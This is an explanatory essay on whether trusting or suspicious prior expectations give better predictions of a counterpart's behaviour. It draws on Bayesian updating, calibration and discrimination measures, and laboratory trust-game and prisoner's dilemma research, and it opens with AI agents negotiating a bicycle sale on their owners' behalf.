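# Assuming Cooperation or Suspicion: How Prior Expectations Affect the Prediction of Other Agents' Behaviour

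## Expectations about a counterpart and how their accuracy is measured

An agent dealing with a stranger, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, starts with some expectation of how the stranger will behave. Trust psychologists, bargaining economists and computer scientists who build programs to play or negotiate against unfamiliar opponents all study this expectation, mostly under different names. In probability terms it is a prior, the set of probabilities an agent assigns to its counterpart's possible behaviours before observing any of them. A prior is trusting if it gives cooperation a high probability and suspicious if it gives cooperation a low one, and either kind may be wrong.

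A software agent might be sent to buy a used bicycle from a seller it knows nothing about. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, writes that such an agent may soon haggle with the seller's agent without checking back with its owner. Loupia adds that, before letting its own agents bargain, the AI company Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models the commercial version, in which the seller delegates pricing to one agent and the buyer delegates search, negotiation and acceptance to another.

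Suppose the seller's agent first says that the bicycle is in good order and that its owner cannot go below €150. The buyer's agent has to decide how much of this to believe, what price the seller would really accept, and whether the bicycle will arrive after payment. Does it predict better if it starts by assuming cooperation or with suspicion? And which starting point is safer if this seller would exploit the buyer's trust?

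### Three games

Researchers mostly study such questions in small games, where the possible moves and the value of each outcome are fixed in advance. Three of these games appear often in the research.

In the prisoner's dilemma two players move at the same time, and each either cooperates or defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version about trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must choose between handing over a cap and keeping it. If each player values the other's cap at 2 and their own at 1, the payoffs are these, with the agent's listed before the counterpart's:

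| | Counterpart hands over its cap | Counterpart keeps its cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hands over its cap** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent keeps its cap** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (3), the reward for mutual cooperation (2), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Keeping the cap gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so in a single round a purely self-interested player doesn't need to predict the other's move. Prediction matters when the players meet repeatedly and can reward or punish earlier moves. It also matters when a player can decline to play for a payoff between 1 and 2, because declining is then the best reply to a defector but a poor one to a cooperator.

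EconPort's online handbook page *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes the rules of the trust game, or investment game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. A sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender passes on any part of their $10, the experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver returns as much or as little as they like. A sender who passes x and gets back y ends with 10 − x + y, and the receiver ends with 10 + 3x − y. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so a sender who expects such a receiver passes nothing, and both stay at $10 when they could have shared up to $40. The sender breaks even when a third of the tripled money comes back. If receivers either return half of it or keep everything, the sender gains on average only if the chance of meeting a returner is above two thirds, so the decision to pass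 money depends on the sender's estimate of that chance.

The bicycle sale is an example of price bargaining with private reservation prices. A reservation price is the worst price a side would accept, and neither side knows the other's. If the buyer's is €200 and the seller's is €120, then at any price in between, the buyer gains €200 minus the price and the seller gains the price minus €120. Without a sale, both gain nothing. In the simplest formal version, both sides submit sealed bids. Under the rule given in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), they trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, at the price halfway between the two bids. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* analyses the same kind of bargaining and derives an equilibrium in which each side's offer depends on its own reservation price and its assessment of the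 other side's.

A buyer who knew that the seller would ask €140 would bid exactly €140. A buyer who expects an ask of €125 and bids that amount loses a purchase that would have gained it €60. One who expects €180 bids €180 and pays €160, €20 more than necessary. In Xie's model, two agents can fail to trade even when both follow the same rule for splitting the gains fairly, because each applies the rule to its own estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer.

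Bargaining has no single move that counts as cooperating. The closest equivalent is honesty, and trusting the seller to be honest can lead a buyer to bid either low or high. A buyer who trusts the seller to ask for little more than its true minimum bids low, while a buyer who believes the seller's statement that €150 is the minimum bids high. An experimenter who reports that negotiators were too trusting or too suspicious therefore has to specify which quantity they misjudged.

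### From prior to posterior

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that sellers come in two types, where a type is a hypothesised rule by which a counterpart chooses its actions. Asked for the bicycle's repair history, a cooperative seller hands over the full record 80% of the time and an uncooperative one 40% of the time. Write p for the prior probability that the seller is cooperative, a for the probability that a cooperative seller does what the buyer has just observed, and b for the probability that an uncooperative seller does it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after the observation:

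posterior = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The rule is simpler in odds form, where the odds of cooperation after the observation are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, a/b. If the seller hands over the record, the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. A buyer with a trusting prior of 0.9 starts at odds of 9:1 and moves to 18:1, a posterior of 0.95. A buyer with a suspicious prior of 0.4 starts at 2:3 and moves to 4:3, a posterior of 0.57. If the seller refuses, the ratio is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and the posteriors are 0.75 for the trusting buyer and 0.18 for the suspicious one.

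In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) state the rule for any number of types and any length of history. The rule multiplies each type's prior probability by the probability that type gave to each action so far, then rescales the results to sum to one. Programs that model opponents by type use this calculation.

After five independent signs as favourable as the repair record, the trusting buyer's probability is 0.997 and the suspicious buyer's is 0.96. The difference is now small in practice, but their odds still differ by a factor of 13.5, as they did at the start. Evidence can change any prior except exactly 0 or 1, because multiplying the odds for those by any likelihood ratio leaves them the same.

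A prior has a strength as well as a level. Suppose two buyers deal with the same seller many times and want to estimate how often it keeps its word. The first buyer's prior carries the same weight as ten past deals, seven of them good, and the second's the same weight as a hundred, seventy of them good. Both forecast a 0.7 chance that the seller will keep its word in the next deal, so their priors have the same level. If the seller then breaks its word five times in a row, the first buyer counts seven good deals in 15 and forecasts 0.47, while the second counts 70 in 105 and still forecasts 0.67. (Statisticians describe such priors with the beta distribution, whose parameters are the imaginary counts of good and bad deals.) How much an agent trusts is therefore separate from how readily it changes its mind, and a suspicious prior can be as hard to shift as a trusting one. An agent may also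 learn slowly because it thinks good sellers break their word nearly as often as bad ones, in which case it will treat each broken promise as weak evidence, whatever its prior.

Psychologists measure generalized trust, which is close to the level of a prior. Carter and Weber (2010), in *Not Pollyannas*, define it as people's default assessments of how trustworthy others are likely to be. They use a questionnaire by Yamagishi and Kosugi that contains statements such as "Most people are basically honest". Agreement with these statements indicates the level of the prior but not its strength, since two people with identical answers may differ a good deal in how many betrayals it would take to change their minds.

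### Calibration, discrimination and the next move

"Better predictions" can mean at least three things, and an agent can be good at one of them and poor at the others.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of all the sellers to whom a well-calibrated buyer gives a 0.7 chance of delivering, about 70% deliver. A single deal cannot show whether a buyer is well calibrated, because a seller who cheats after a forecast of 0.9 may be the one in ten expected to cheat. The base rate is the actual share of counterparts in a population who cooperate. A buyer who knows that it is 0.7 and forecasts 0.7 for every seller is perfectly calibrated, even if the buyer cannot tell honest sellers from dishonest ones.

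Discrimination is the ability to tell cooperators from defectors. Its usual measures come from signal detection theory, a framework for judgments based on noisy evidence (Wixted, 2026). When the task is to detect cooperators, the hit rate is the share of cooperators the agent calls cooperators, and the correct rejection rate is the share of defectors it calls defectors. The false alarm rate is the share of defectors it wrongly calls cooperators, which equals one minus the correct rejection rate. An experimenter can't measure discrimination by testing an agent on cooperators alone, because an agent that calls everyone a cooperator would score 100%.

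The theory assumes that every counterpart produces an impression of some strength, that cooperators on average produce stronger impressions of honesty than defectors, and that the two sets of impressions overlap. The agent sets a criterion and calls "cooperator" whatever exceeds it. The distance between the averages of the two sets, in standard deviations, is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

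where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The general lean towards one answer, called bias, has its own measure, c, which is minus the average of the same two z values. It is zero for a balanced judge and negative for one who leans towards the answer "cooperator".

Wixted's example of two hypothetical people in a memory test also applies to judges of sellers. Judge A recognises 84% of the cooperators and 84% of the defectors, while Judge B recognises 98% of the cooperators but only 50% of the defectors. Both have the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.0), but B has a lower criterion (c = −1, against 0 for A). With equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, A looks like the better judge, with 84% correct against 74%. If 90% of sellers are cooperators, B looks better, with 93% correct against 84%, although neither judge's sensitivity has changed.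 Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, advise against using plain accuracy as a measure because many combinations of sensitivity and bias produce the same percentage.

In lie-detection research the target is usually the liar, so Carter and Weber count a hit when a judge calls a liar a liar. Swapping the labels this way does not change d′. A judge who catches all of four liars has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Wixted's standard correction replaces that 1 with 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875, a large adjustment based on only four cases. d′ also assumes that impressions of cooperators and defectors follow normal curves of equal width. When that is doubtful, researchers often plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion and report the area under the curve, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

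Accuracy can also be measured by how well an agent forecasts the counterpart's next move, which is different from how well it identifies the counterpart's type. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. Most people would call this player a cooperative type, yet it defects straight after a defection, so an agent can classify it correctly and still forecast its next move wrongly. An agent can also forecast many moves correctly with no idea of types, by expecting the counterpart to repeat its last move. In bargaining the next move is a price, so the natural measure is the difference in euros between the forecast and the actual offer.

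Two people's predictions of a counterpart's move also differ less than their beliefs about its type. In the repair record example, the trusting buyer, at 0.9, expects the seller to hand over the record with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. For the suspicious buyer, at 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.56. The buyers differ by 0.5 about the seller's type but by only 0.2 about what the seller will do.

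### The Brier score and the base rate

Researchers often summarise the quality of a set of probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, devised it for rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters tend to aim for a better score instead of stating what they believe. His original formula adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the version now common.

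Let the base rate of cooperation be 0.7, and let a buyer with no information about individual sellers forecast 0.9 for all of them. In 70% of cases the seller cooperates and the squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01. In the other 30% the seller defects and the gap is 0.9² = 0.81. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The same sum for other forecasts, and for a population in which only half of the sellers cooperate, gives:

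| Forecast for every seller | Expected score, base rate 0.7 | Expected score, base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (trusting) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 (suspicious) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The trusting forecast scores better than the suspicious one in the more honest population and worse in the less honest one, even though the buyers are the same. For a constant forecast f and a base rate r, the expected score is r(1 − r) + (f − r)², so the forecast nearer to the base rate gets the lower, better score. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4 score equally at a base rate of 0.65. The best constant forecast is the base rate, as Brier showed with an example of ten days, three of them rainy. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every day scores 0.42 on the original scale, and forecasting 0.2 scores 0.44.

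This result depends on squaring the gaps. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, notes that absolute gaps would favour extreme forecasts. If 70% of sellers cooperate, a buyer scored on absolute gaps would do better to declare every seller certain to cooperate (an average gap of 0.30) than to state the true probability of 0.7 (an average gap of 0.42). The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can expect to do best by reporting its actual probabilities.

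Kolassa also explains how to divide the score into three parts. Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. Resolution is the credit for sorting cases into groups whose actual frequencies differ. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), which depends only on the population and is largest when half of it cooperates. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. A constant forecast has no resolution, so the rows of the table differ only in calibration. If the base rate is 0.7 and the buyer can divide sellers into two equal groups, one in which 90% cooperate and one in which 50% do, and forecasts each group's rate, its expected score is 0.17. This is 0.04 better than the 0.21 of the buyer who knows only the base rate. The gain happens to equal the 0.04 that the trusting buyer loses by always forecasting 0.9.

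A buyer who scores well at predicting whether sellers are honest can still make bad deals, because paying a cheat and walking away from an honest seller may cost very different amounts.

### How a prior could change discrimination

A prior directly changes the first forecast. Whether it makes that forecast more or less accurate depends on the base rate, so a general argument about trust cannot settle the question. Bayes' rule explains why the prior's effect on discrimination is less direct.

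Consider two buyers who see the same evidence about a hundred sellers and agree on how likely each type of seller is to produce it, but have different priors. Each buyer's posterior odds for a seller are that seller's likelihood ratio multiplied by the buyer's prior odds, which are the same for every seller. Multiplying the ratios by a constant does not change their order, so the trusting buyer and the suspicious buyer rank the sellers identically from most to least likely to cooperate. They therefore have the same discrimination and would make the same choice between two sellers.

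What differs is where each of them draws the line. An agent that calls a seller cooperative whenever the posterior exceeds one half is using a criterion of

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With a d′ of 2.0, the prior of 0.9 puts the criterion at −1.1. The trusting buyer then recognises 98% of cooperators and 46% of defectors, which is very close to Judge B's profile. The prior of 0.4 puts the criterion at 0.2, and the suspicious buyer recognises 79% of cooperators and 89% of defectors. An observer who counted only the defectors each buyer recognised would conclude that suspicion makes buyers better at telling the two apart, and one who counted only the cooperators would conclude the opposite. Because the formula divides by d′, a given prior moves the criterion further from the middle when the evidence is less informative. Lynn and Barrett make the corresponding point that the best criterion should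 depend more on the base rate when targets and non-targets are difficult to tell apart.

The argument holds only if both buyers have the same evidence and read it in the same way, and in real dealings a prior can upset either condition. It can change which evidence an agent gathers. A buyer who pays in advance risks losing the money but finds out whether each seller delivers, while one who refuses never finds out which of the refused sellers would have delivered. A prior can also change how closely an agent examines the evidence it has. A buyer sure of the seller's honesty may skim the repair record and miss the entry about the cracked frame.

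An expectation can also change how the counterpart behaves. Suppose the suspicious buyer opens with an accusation, and the share of cooperative sellers who produce the repair record drops from 80% to 50%, while the share of uncooperative sellers who do so stays at 40%. The likelihood ratio of a produced record falls from 2 to 1.25, so the buyer's accusation has made the two kinds of seller harder to tell apart.

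## What people expect of strangers and how far off they are

How accurately a prior predicts a stranger's behaviour at a first meeting depends on how often people cooperate with strangers. Laboratory games give the clearest figures, because the experimenter records every choice.

### Rates of cooperation in the laboratory

The largest body of data comes from social dilemmas, games such as the prisoner's dilemma and versions of it for larger groups. Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, pooled 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. Cooperation rose slightly over this period, though many people believed it had declined. In the regression in their *Supplementary Materials*, the odds of cooperation grow by about 0.6% a year, enough to raise a rate of 40% in 1956 to 49% in 2017. Americans' stated trust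 in strangers fell over several of these decades, so they expected less of strangers while cooperation was rising. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, found a faster rise in cooperation there between 1999 and 2019.

The rules of the game affect cooperation more than the decade in which it is played. In the same American data, letting players communicate raises the odds of cooperation by about 70%, and letting them reward or punish each other raises the odds by nearly 50%. A group that would otherwise cooperate 40% of the time would reach about 53% with communication and 50% with rewards or punishments. Cooperation also rises with the K index, which is the reward for mutual cooperation minus the punishment for mutual defection, divided by the temptation payoff minus the sucker's payoff. For the exchange of caps it is (2 − 1)/(3 − 0), or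 one third. Yet all these features and the year together account for only about 11% of the variation in cooperation rates, so someone who knows the payoffs and the rules still can't estimate the base rate closely. Yuan and colleagues set aside seven samples as outliers because at least 93% of the choices in them were cooperative.

Results in trust games vary just as widely. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin collected 84 replications of the original trust game from 29 countries. The average share of their money that senders passed on ranged from 31% to 76% across studies. Differences in procedure explained about 40% of the variance in the amounts sent and 30% of the variance in the share returned. In *Trust games* (2011), they analysed 162 replications and found that the amount sent depends on whether the counterpart is simulated, while the share returned depends on how much the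 experimenter multiplies the money.

### Too much trust or too little

In 2009 the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning compared such rates with what players expected. They used a trust game with two choices on each side. The first player could keep $5 or hand it to an unknown partner, in whose hands it became $20, and the partner could then return $10 or keep everything. First players also estimated the chance that the partner would return the money. Separately, they named the lowest chance of winning at which they would stake $5 on a lottery that paid $10. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, report these results:

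| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of repayment | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance required to play the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| First players who handed over the money | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who chose to repay | 79% | 90% |

The first players trusted more than their own beliefs justified. Only 30% thought repayment was at least as likely as the minimum chance of winning they required to accept the lottery, yet about twice as many handed over the money. But partners repaid more often than the average player required, so the players still trusted too little given how partners behaved.

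Their forecasts were poor. In the first study, forecasting a 0.45 chance of repayment for every partner would have given a Brier score of 0.28. Forecasting that every partner was certain to repay, though overconfident, would have given a lower and therefore better score of 0.21.

Dunning and colleagues argue that players handed over money they expected to lose largely because of a social norm. People feel that they ought to trust, and that refusing would insult the partner's character. This makes choices an unreliable guide to prior expectations. An observer who inferred these players' expectations from their behaviour would have thought them much more optimistic than they were.

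The norm also depends on how the game is presented. In two later studies, Dunning and colleagues gave 121 and 97 students the same payoffs in two forms, a trust game and a simultaneous choice modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. (They acknowledge that it is not a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator.) In the trust game, 63% and 56% of the students took the risky option, compared with 31% and 36% in the simultaneous game. Their expectations differed less between the games. They put the chance of a cooperative partner at 44% and 49% in the trust game and at 39% and 34% in the simultaneous one.

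The last pair of estimates nearly matches the 31% and 36% who cooperated, but this doesn't establish that low expectations were right in this game, because the two sets of figures describe different roles. A student cooperated by risking $5, whereas a partner cooperated by passing up an extra $5.

A repayment rate of 79% or 90% also does not apply to every partner who faces such payoffs. When the experimenters made first players' decisions completely private, these players trusted as often as before, but their partners repaid less often.

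### Expecting others to resemble oneself

Individuals differ widely from these averages, partly because of their own inclination to cooperate. Psychologists measure this inclination as social value orientation, the weight someone gives to another person's payoff. A typical question offers three ways of dividing points: 500 for each person, 560 for oneself and 300 for the other, or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. People who consistently choose the equal split are classed as prosocial, and those who choose 560 points for themselves are classed as individualists. Competitors choose 490, giving up points to get further ahead of the other person.

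Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 33 studies with 4,793 participants. Prosocial people expected more cooperation than individualists and competitors did. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, which means the average prosocial person was more optimistic than about two thirds of people in the other two groups. A correction for possible publication bias reduced the difference to 0.3. Individualists and competitors had nearly the same expectations as each other.

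The choice could instead affect the stated expectation, if people who have decided to defect justify themselves by saying that everyone else would. As evidence against this, Pletzer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies, in which expectations and cooperation were equally closely related whether the experimenter asked for the expectation before or after the choice. This evidence is helpful but not decisive, because a player may settle on a move before anyone asks about it. Experiments in which changing people's expectations increases cooperation are better evidence that expectations affect choices.

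Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own choices or traits the false consensus effect. Some projection of this kind is reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about a population might consider every rate of cooperation equally likely. In the imaginary counts used earlier for the strength of a prior, this is a prior of one cooperator and one defector. Counting the person's own choice as the first real observation gives an estimated cooperation rate of 2/3 for someone who would cooperate and 1/3 for someone who would defect. If both then watch ten strangers, five of whom cooperate, their estimates become 7/13 (0.54) and 6/13 (0.46). Aksoy and Weesie (2013), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Biased Beliefs and Distributional Other-Regarding Preferences*, note that the effect would be truly false only if people ignored information about what others chose.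 Their participants had received no such information, so projection was a sensible starting point.

### The triangle, false consensus and cone hypotheses

Competitive people may expect competition because they project their own competitiveness onto others. Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, proposed another explanation, that competitors provoke competition from others and so learn to expect it.

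Suppose, for example, that half of all strangers always defect and the other half play tit-for-tat. A player who cooperates for ten rounds with each stranger sees cooperation in half of all moves and can easily tell that there are two kinds of people. A player who always defects sees each tit-for-tat stranger cooperate in the first round and retaliate in the other nine. This player sees cooperation in only 5% of moves and may well conclude that everybody is competitive. Both players accurately report what they saw, even though they met the same population.

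Kelley and Stahelski expected cooperators to believe that other people vary in how cooperative they are, and competitors to believe that everyone is competitive. This is called the "triangle hypothesis" because a diagram of these beliefs forms a triangle, which spans the whole range from cooperative to competitive for the most cooperative people and narrows to a point for the most competitive.

Kelley and Stahelski inferred the pattern from prisoner's dilemma experiments and looked for it elsewhere, including in research on authoritarian personalities. People low in authoritarianism tended to play and think like cooperators, and those high in it like competitors. In the game experiments, players declared a cooperative or competitive goal, played repeated rounds, and stated what they expected of others. Pletzer and colleagues list two such data sets that Kelley and Stahelski published in 1970.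 Among 219 players in a ten-round game, those with cooperative goals expected about one standard deviation more cooperation than those with competitive goals. Among 101 players in a thirty-round game, the difference was 0.39 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero.

Pletzer and colleagues' main analysis excluded studies that used the older method of measuring personality, in which people choose a goal for a game, because choosing a cooperative goal is so close to choosing to cooperate. Including these studies raises the overall difference from 0.41 to 0.64 standard deviations, so the older method probably exaggerates how strongly beliefs are related to personality.

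A difference in average expectations also can't establish the triangle hypothesis, because its rivals predict one too. The false consensus hypothesis has everyone project their own orientation. The cone hypothesis, which Iedema and Poppe put forward in the 1990s, adds that individualists do so most strongly, possibly because people in general already regard self-interest as the normal human motive. The three hypotheses differ in how varied each group expects other people to be:

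| Hypothesis | Cooperators expect | Individualists expect | Competitors expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | A wide mixture | Mostly competition | Almost only competition |
| False consensus | Many cooperators | Many individualists | Many competitors |
| Cone | Many cooperators, but a wide mixture | Mostly individualists, with little variety | Many competitors, but a wide mixture |

How much people expect strangers to differ from one another affects how they learn. Someone who thinks all strangers are competitive has a prior for cooperation close to zero, and a few friendly moves will hardly change it, whereas someone who expects a mixture has reason to watch what each stranger does.

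Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, tested the triangle hypothesis on 158 people. They paired cooperators and noncooperators with partners of either kind and varied whether the payoffs favoured cooperation or competition. The results largely supported the hypothesis. Noncooperators expected competition and misidentified cooperative opponents, and their other perceptions did not change with the partner or the payoffs. Cooperators expected a variety of people and judged each opponent by what that opponent did. However, partners with different dispositions came to behave more like each other, so the hypothesis needed some revision.

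Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, varied the player's own behaviour instead. In a study of 784 undergraduates, they had competitors agree to play as cooperators, to test whether they would come to see others as cooperators do. If pessimism belonged to a fixed type of person, it should have persisted after the change of role. The researchers concluded that it had not, and that people's view of others depends on the role they have chosen for the moment. This is strong evidence against stable types with characteristic beliefs. It is weaker evidence against the idea that one's own moves shape one's expectations, since the competitors who changed their view had also changed how they played.

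Paul Van Lange's 1992 test distinguished individualists from competitors. Pletzer and colleagues include its 123 Dutch participants in their meta-analysis. Prosocial participants expected more cooperation than individualists or competitors did, by more than 0.7 standard deviations in each case, while individualists and competitors expected almost the same amount. This result fits the triangle hypothesis, but the other hypotheses also predict it for a prisoner's dilemma, because individualists who expect others to be individualists and competitors who expect others to be competitors both forecast defection. Pletzer and colleagues say this limitation applies to their whole meta-analysis.

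Aksoy and Weesie (2012), in *Beliefs about the social orientations of others*, avoided the problem by estimating people's preferences directly, along with the average and the spread of the preferences they attributed to others. Their model can be written as

value of an outcome = own payoff + s × other's payoff − e × gap between the payoffs

where s is the weight on the other person's payoff and e the weight on equality. Both are near zero for individualists, higher for cooperators and egalitarians, and lower for competitors. People with higher weights believed that others had higher weights too, as all three hypotheses predict. But the people who expected the least variety were the individualists, in the middle of the scale. The triangle hypothesis puts the narrowest beliefs at the competitive end, so this result favours the cone.

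Aksoy and Weesie's 2013 study, which paid participants for accurate estimates of other people's choices, only partly supported the cone model. The variety participants expected in others followed the predicted U-shape for one of the two preference parameters and showed no significant pattern for the other. The cone model is still the best-supported account of what people believe about others' motives, though the evidence comes from few studies. In repeated games, it matters whether a player takes selfish counterparts for individualists or competitors. Individualists will cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner when it benefits them, while competitors tend to defect regardless. A player who takes all selfish counterparts for competitors will therefore miss deals that individualists would keep.

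### Pessimism beyond projection

This projection does not explain why expectations in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game were so low on average. If all players had expected their partners to act as they themselves would, the average estimate in the first study would have been near 79%, the share who repaid, instead of 45%.

In a summary that Psychologie Aktuell published, Fetchenhauer and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why people underestimate others. People may do so to be on the safe side, because misplaced trust can leave them worse off, or they may find out about misplaced trust more often than about misplaced suspicion. Pletzer and colleagues mention a third possible reason, the widespread belief that self-interest drives most social behaviour.

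People are also too pessimistic about how others see a conflict. A zero-sum belief is the belief that one side can gain only what the other loses. In 12 studies with 2,615 participants, *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) found a stable tendency to overestimate how far other people hold such beliefs. In the bicycle sale, a buyer might gladly pay more for early delivery that costs the seller nothing, but may never suggest it if they wrongly assume that the seller sees only a fight over the price. A buyer could misjudge the seller's view of the bargain in this way and still predict the seller's honesty correctly.

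### When the suspicious forecast is closer

Suspicion was less accurate than assuming cooperation in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trust game, but it can be more accurate in games where betrayal pays well and few people resist it. Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, had students at Brown University play 24 trust games with different payoffs. They measured the trustee's temptation as the extra money gained by betraying, divided by the trustee's total payoff from betrayal. They measured the trustor's risk as the possible loss from trusting, divided by the difference between the trustor's payoffs from reciprocity and betrayal. This risk ratio equals the share of trustees who must reciprocate for trustors to break even on average.

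In half of the games this ratio was about a quarter, and in the other half about three quarters. Trusting was profitable on average in only six of the 24 games. So in at least six of the low-risk games, no more than about a quarter of trustees can have reciprocated. A forecast of 0.45 was far too low for the partners in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's first study, but it would have been too high in those games.

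The payoffs alone do not explain this contrast. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game, a partner could keep $20 instead of $10, a temptation of 0.5, which lies between Evans and Krueger's medium (0.35) and high (0.60) levels. Even so, most partners repaid. A prior taken from one experiment could therefore be badly wrong in another with a similar temptation.

In Evans and Krueger's experiment, trustees nevertheless reciprocated much less often when temptation was high (a correlation of −0.81 across the games). Trust was less closely related to temptation (−0.41) than to the trustor's own risk (−0.91). Some trustors had to open boxes on a screen to see the payoffs. In 31% of cases they skipped one or both of the figures needed to work out the trustee's temptation, about twice the rate at which they skipped a figure needed for their own risk. In a second experiment, trustors understood that temptation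 makes betrayal more likely but underestimated by how much. Evans and Krueger conclude that people trust too much when reciprocity is unlikely and too little when it is likely. Raising or lowering everyone's prior by the same amount would correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

Trustworthiness also differs between populations, not only between games, and trust does not seem to vary with it. In their earlier analysis, Johnson and Mislin controlled for experimental procedure and found that receivers return less in countries with more income inequality or ethnic division. A one standard deviation increase in either was associated with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in the average share returned. The amounts senders passed on showed no such relation. Since people also send money for reasons other than expected repayment, this is only indirect evidence about priors,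 but it suggests that the same willingness to trust can be too cautious in one country and too generous in another.

People project their own trustworthiness onto others, so the direction of their error also depends on how trustworthy they are. *The Right Amount of Trust* found that highly trustworthy people tend to be too optimistic about others and are cheated more often, while less trustworthy people tend to be too pessimistic and miss profitable opportunities. Income was highest among people with a middling level of trust, close to the average trustworthiness of the population. But income may affect whom people meet and how much they trust them, so this pattern does not prove that accurate beliefs raise income.

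## Whether trusting people are better at telling cooperators from defectors

Someone can misjudge how many strangers cooperate and still be good at telling which ones will. Most people assume suspicion helps with this. In *Trust and Social Intelligence* (2011), the Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi reports asking hundreds of students about two proverbs, one saying to regard everyone as a thief and the other saying that you will never meet a devil as you walk through the social world. Of these students, 66% thought believers in the first proverb were smarter, and 54% thought they were more likely to succeed in life. Carter and Weber asked 46 MBA students which of two equally capable managers should interview job applicants at a company that had suffered from dishonest recruits. Thirty-nine chose the less trusting manager, mostly because they thought trusting people were gullible.

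Yamagishi argued that they have it backwards, and that trusting people are on average better at reading others.

### Why trust and skill might go together

Yamagishi's argument starts from the opportunities people miss by playing safe. A buyer who deals only with a cousin runs little risk but misses every better offer from a stranger. A buyer who deals with strangers gets some of those offers but also meets some cheats. That gives the second buyer a reason to learn the signs of a cheat and plenty of practice at it, both of which the first buyer lacks.

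Carter and Weber distinguish two causal paths in this argument. Trust may produce skill, because trusting people take social risks and learn from the results. Skill may also produce trust, because assuming that most people are honest is less risky for someone who can spot a cheat. Someone who can't is safer suspecting everybody. Yamagishi thinks the two paths reinforce each other. Distrustful people avoid strangers and so remain unskilled. When they do take a risk, it tends to go badly, and they conclude that they were right to distrust others.

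If this is correct, the trusting buyer in the Bayesian example would interpret the same evidence better than the suspicious buyer, so the two would no longer rank sellers identically. The theory therefore predicts that trusting people have a higher d′, not just a different criterion.

### Predicting choices in games

*Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust* (Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi, 1997) reports the first direct test. Strangers discussed a neutral topic without knowing that they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. After playing, they guessed what the others had chosen. High scorers on a trust questionnaire guessed more accurately than low scorers. According to *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), only the high scorers were accurate at all.

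*Cheater Detection in Social Exchange* (Yamagishi and Kosugi, 1999) reports three more experiments with one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, played among classmates who had known each other for a few months. Overall, the classmates did no better than chance at telling cooperators from defectors. High trusters were more accurate than others at detecting cheaters when the game was anonymous. When the players knew who their partners were, people with high social anxiety were more accurate, and they were also better at saying who in the class liked whom. One plausible reason is that an anonymous choice depends mainly on a player's character, while a choice towards a known classmate depends on the relationship, which anxious people may watch more closely. If so, trusting people would be better only at predicting choices that depend mainly on character.

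The result for the whole class also makes high trusters' advantage harder to interpret. If the class average is no better than chance and high trusters did better than chance, the rest must have done worse than chance. With no skill, they would be expected to score at chance, so they were either unlucky or following a misleading rule, such as assuming that other people would choose as they did themselves.

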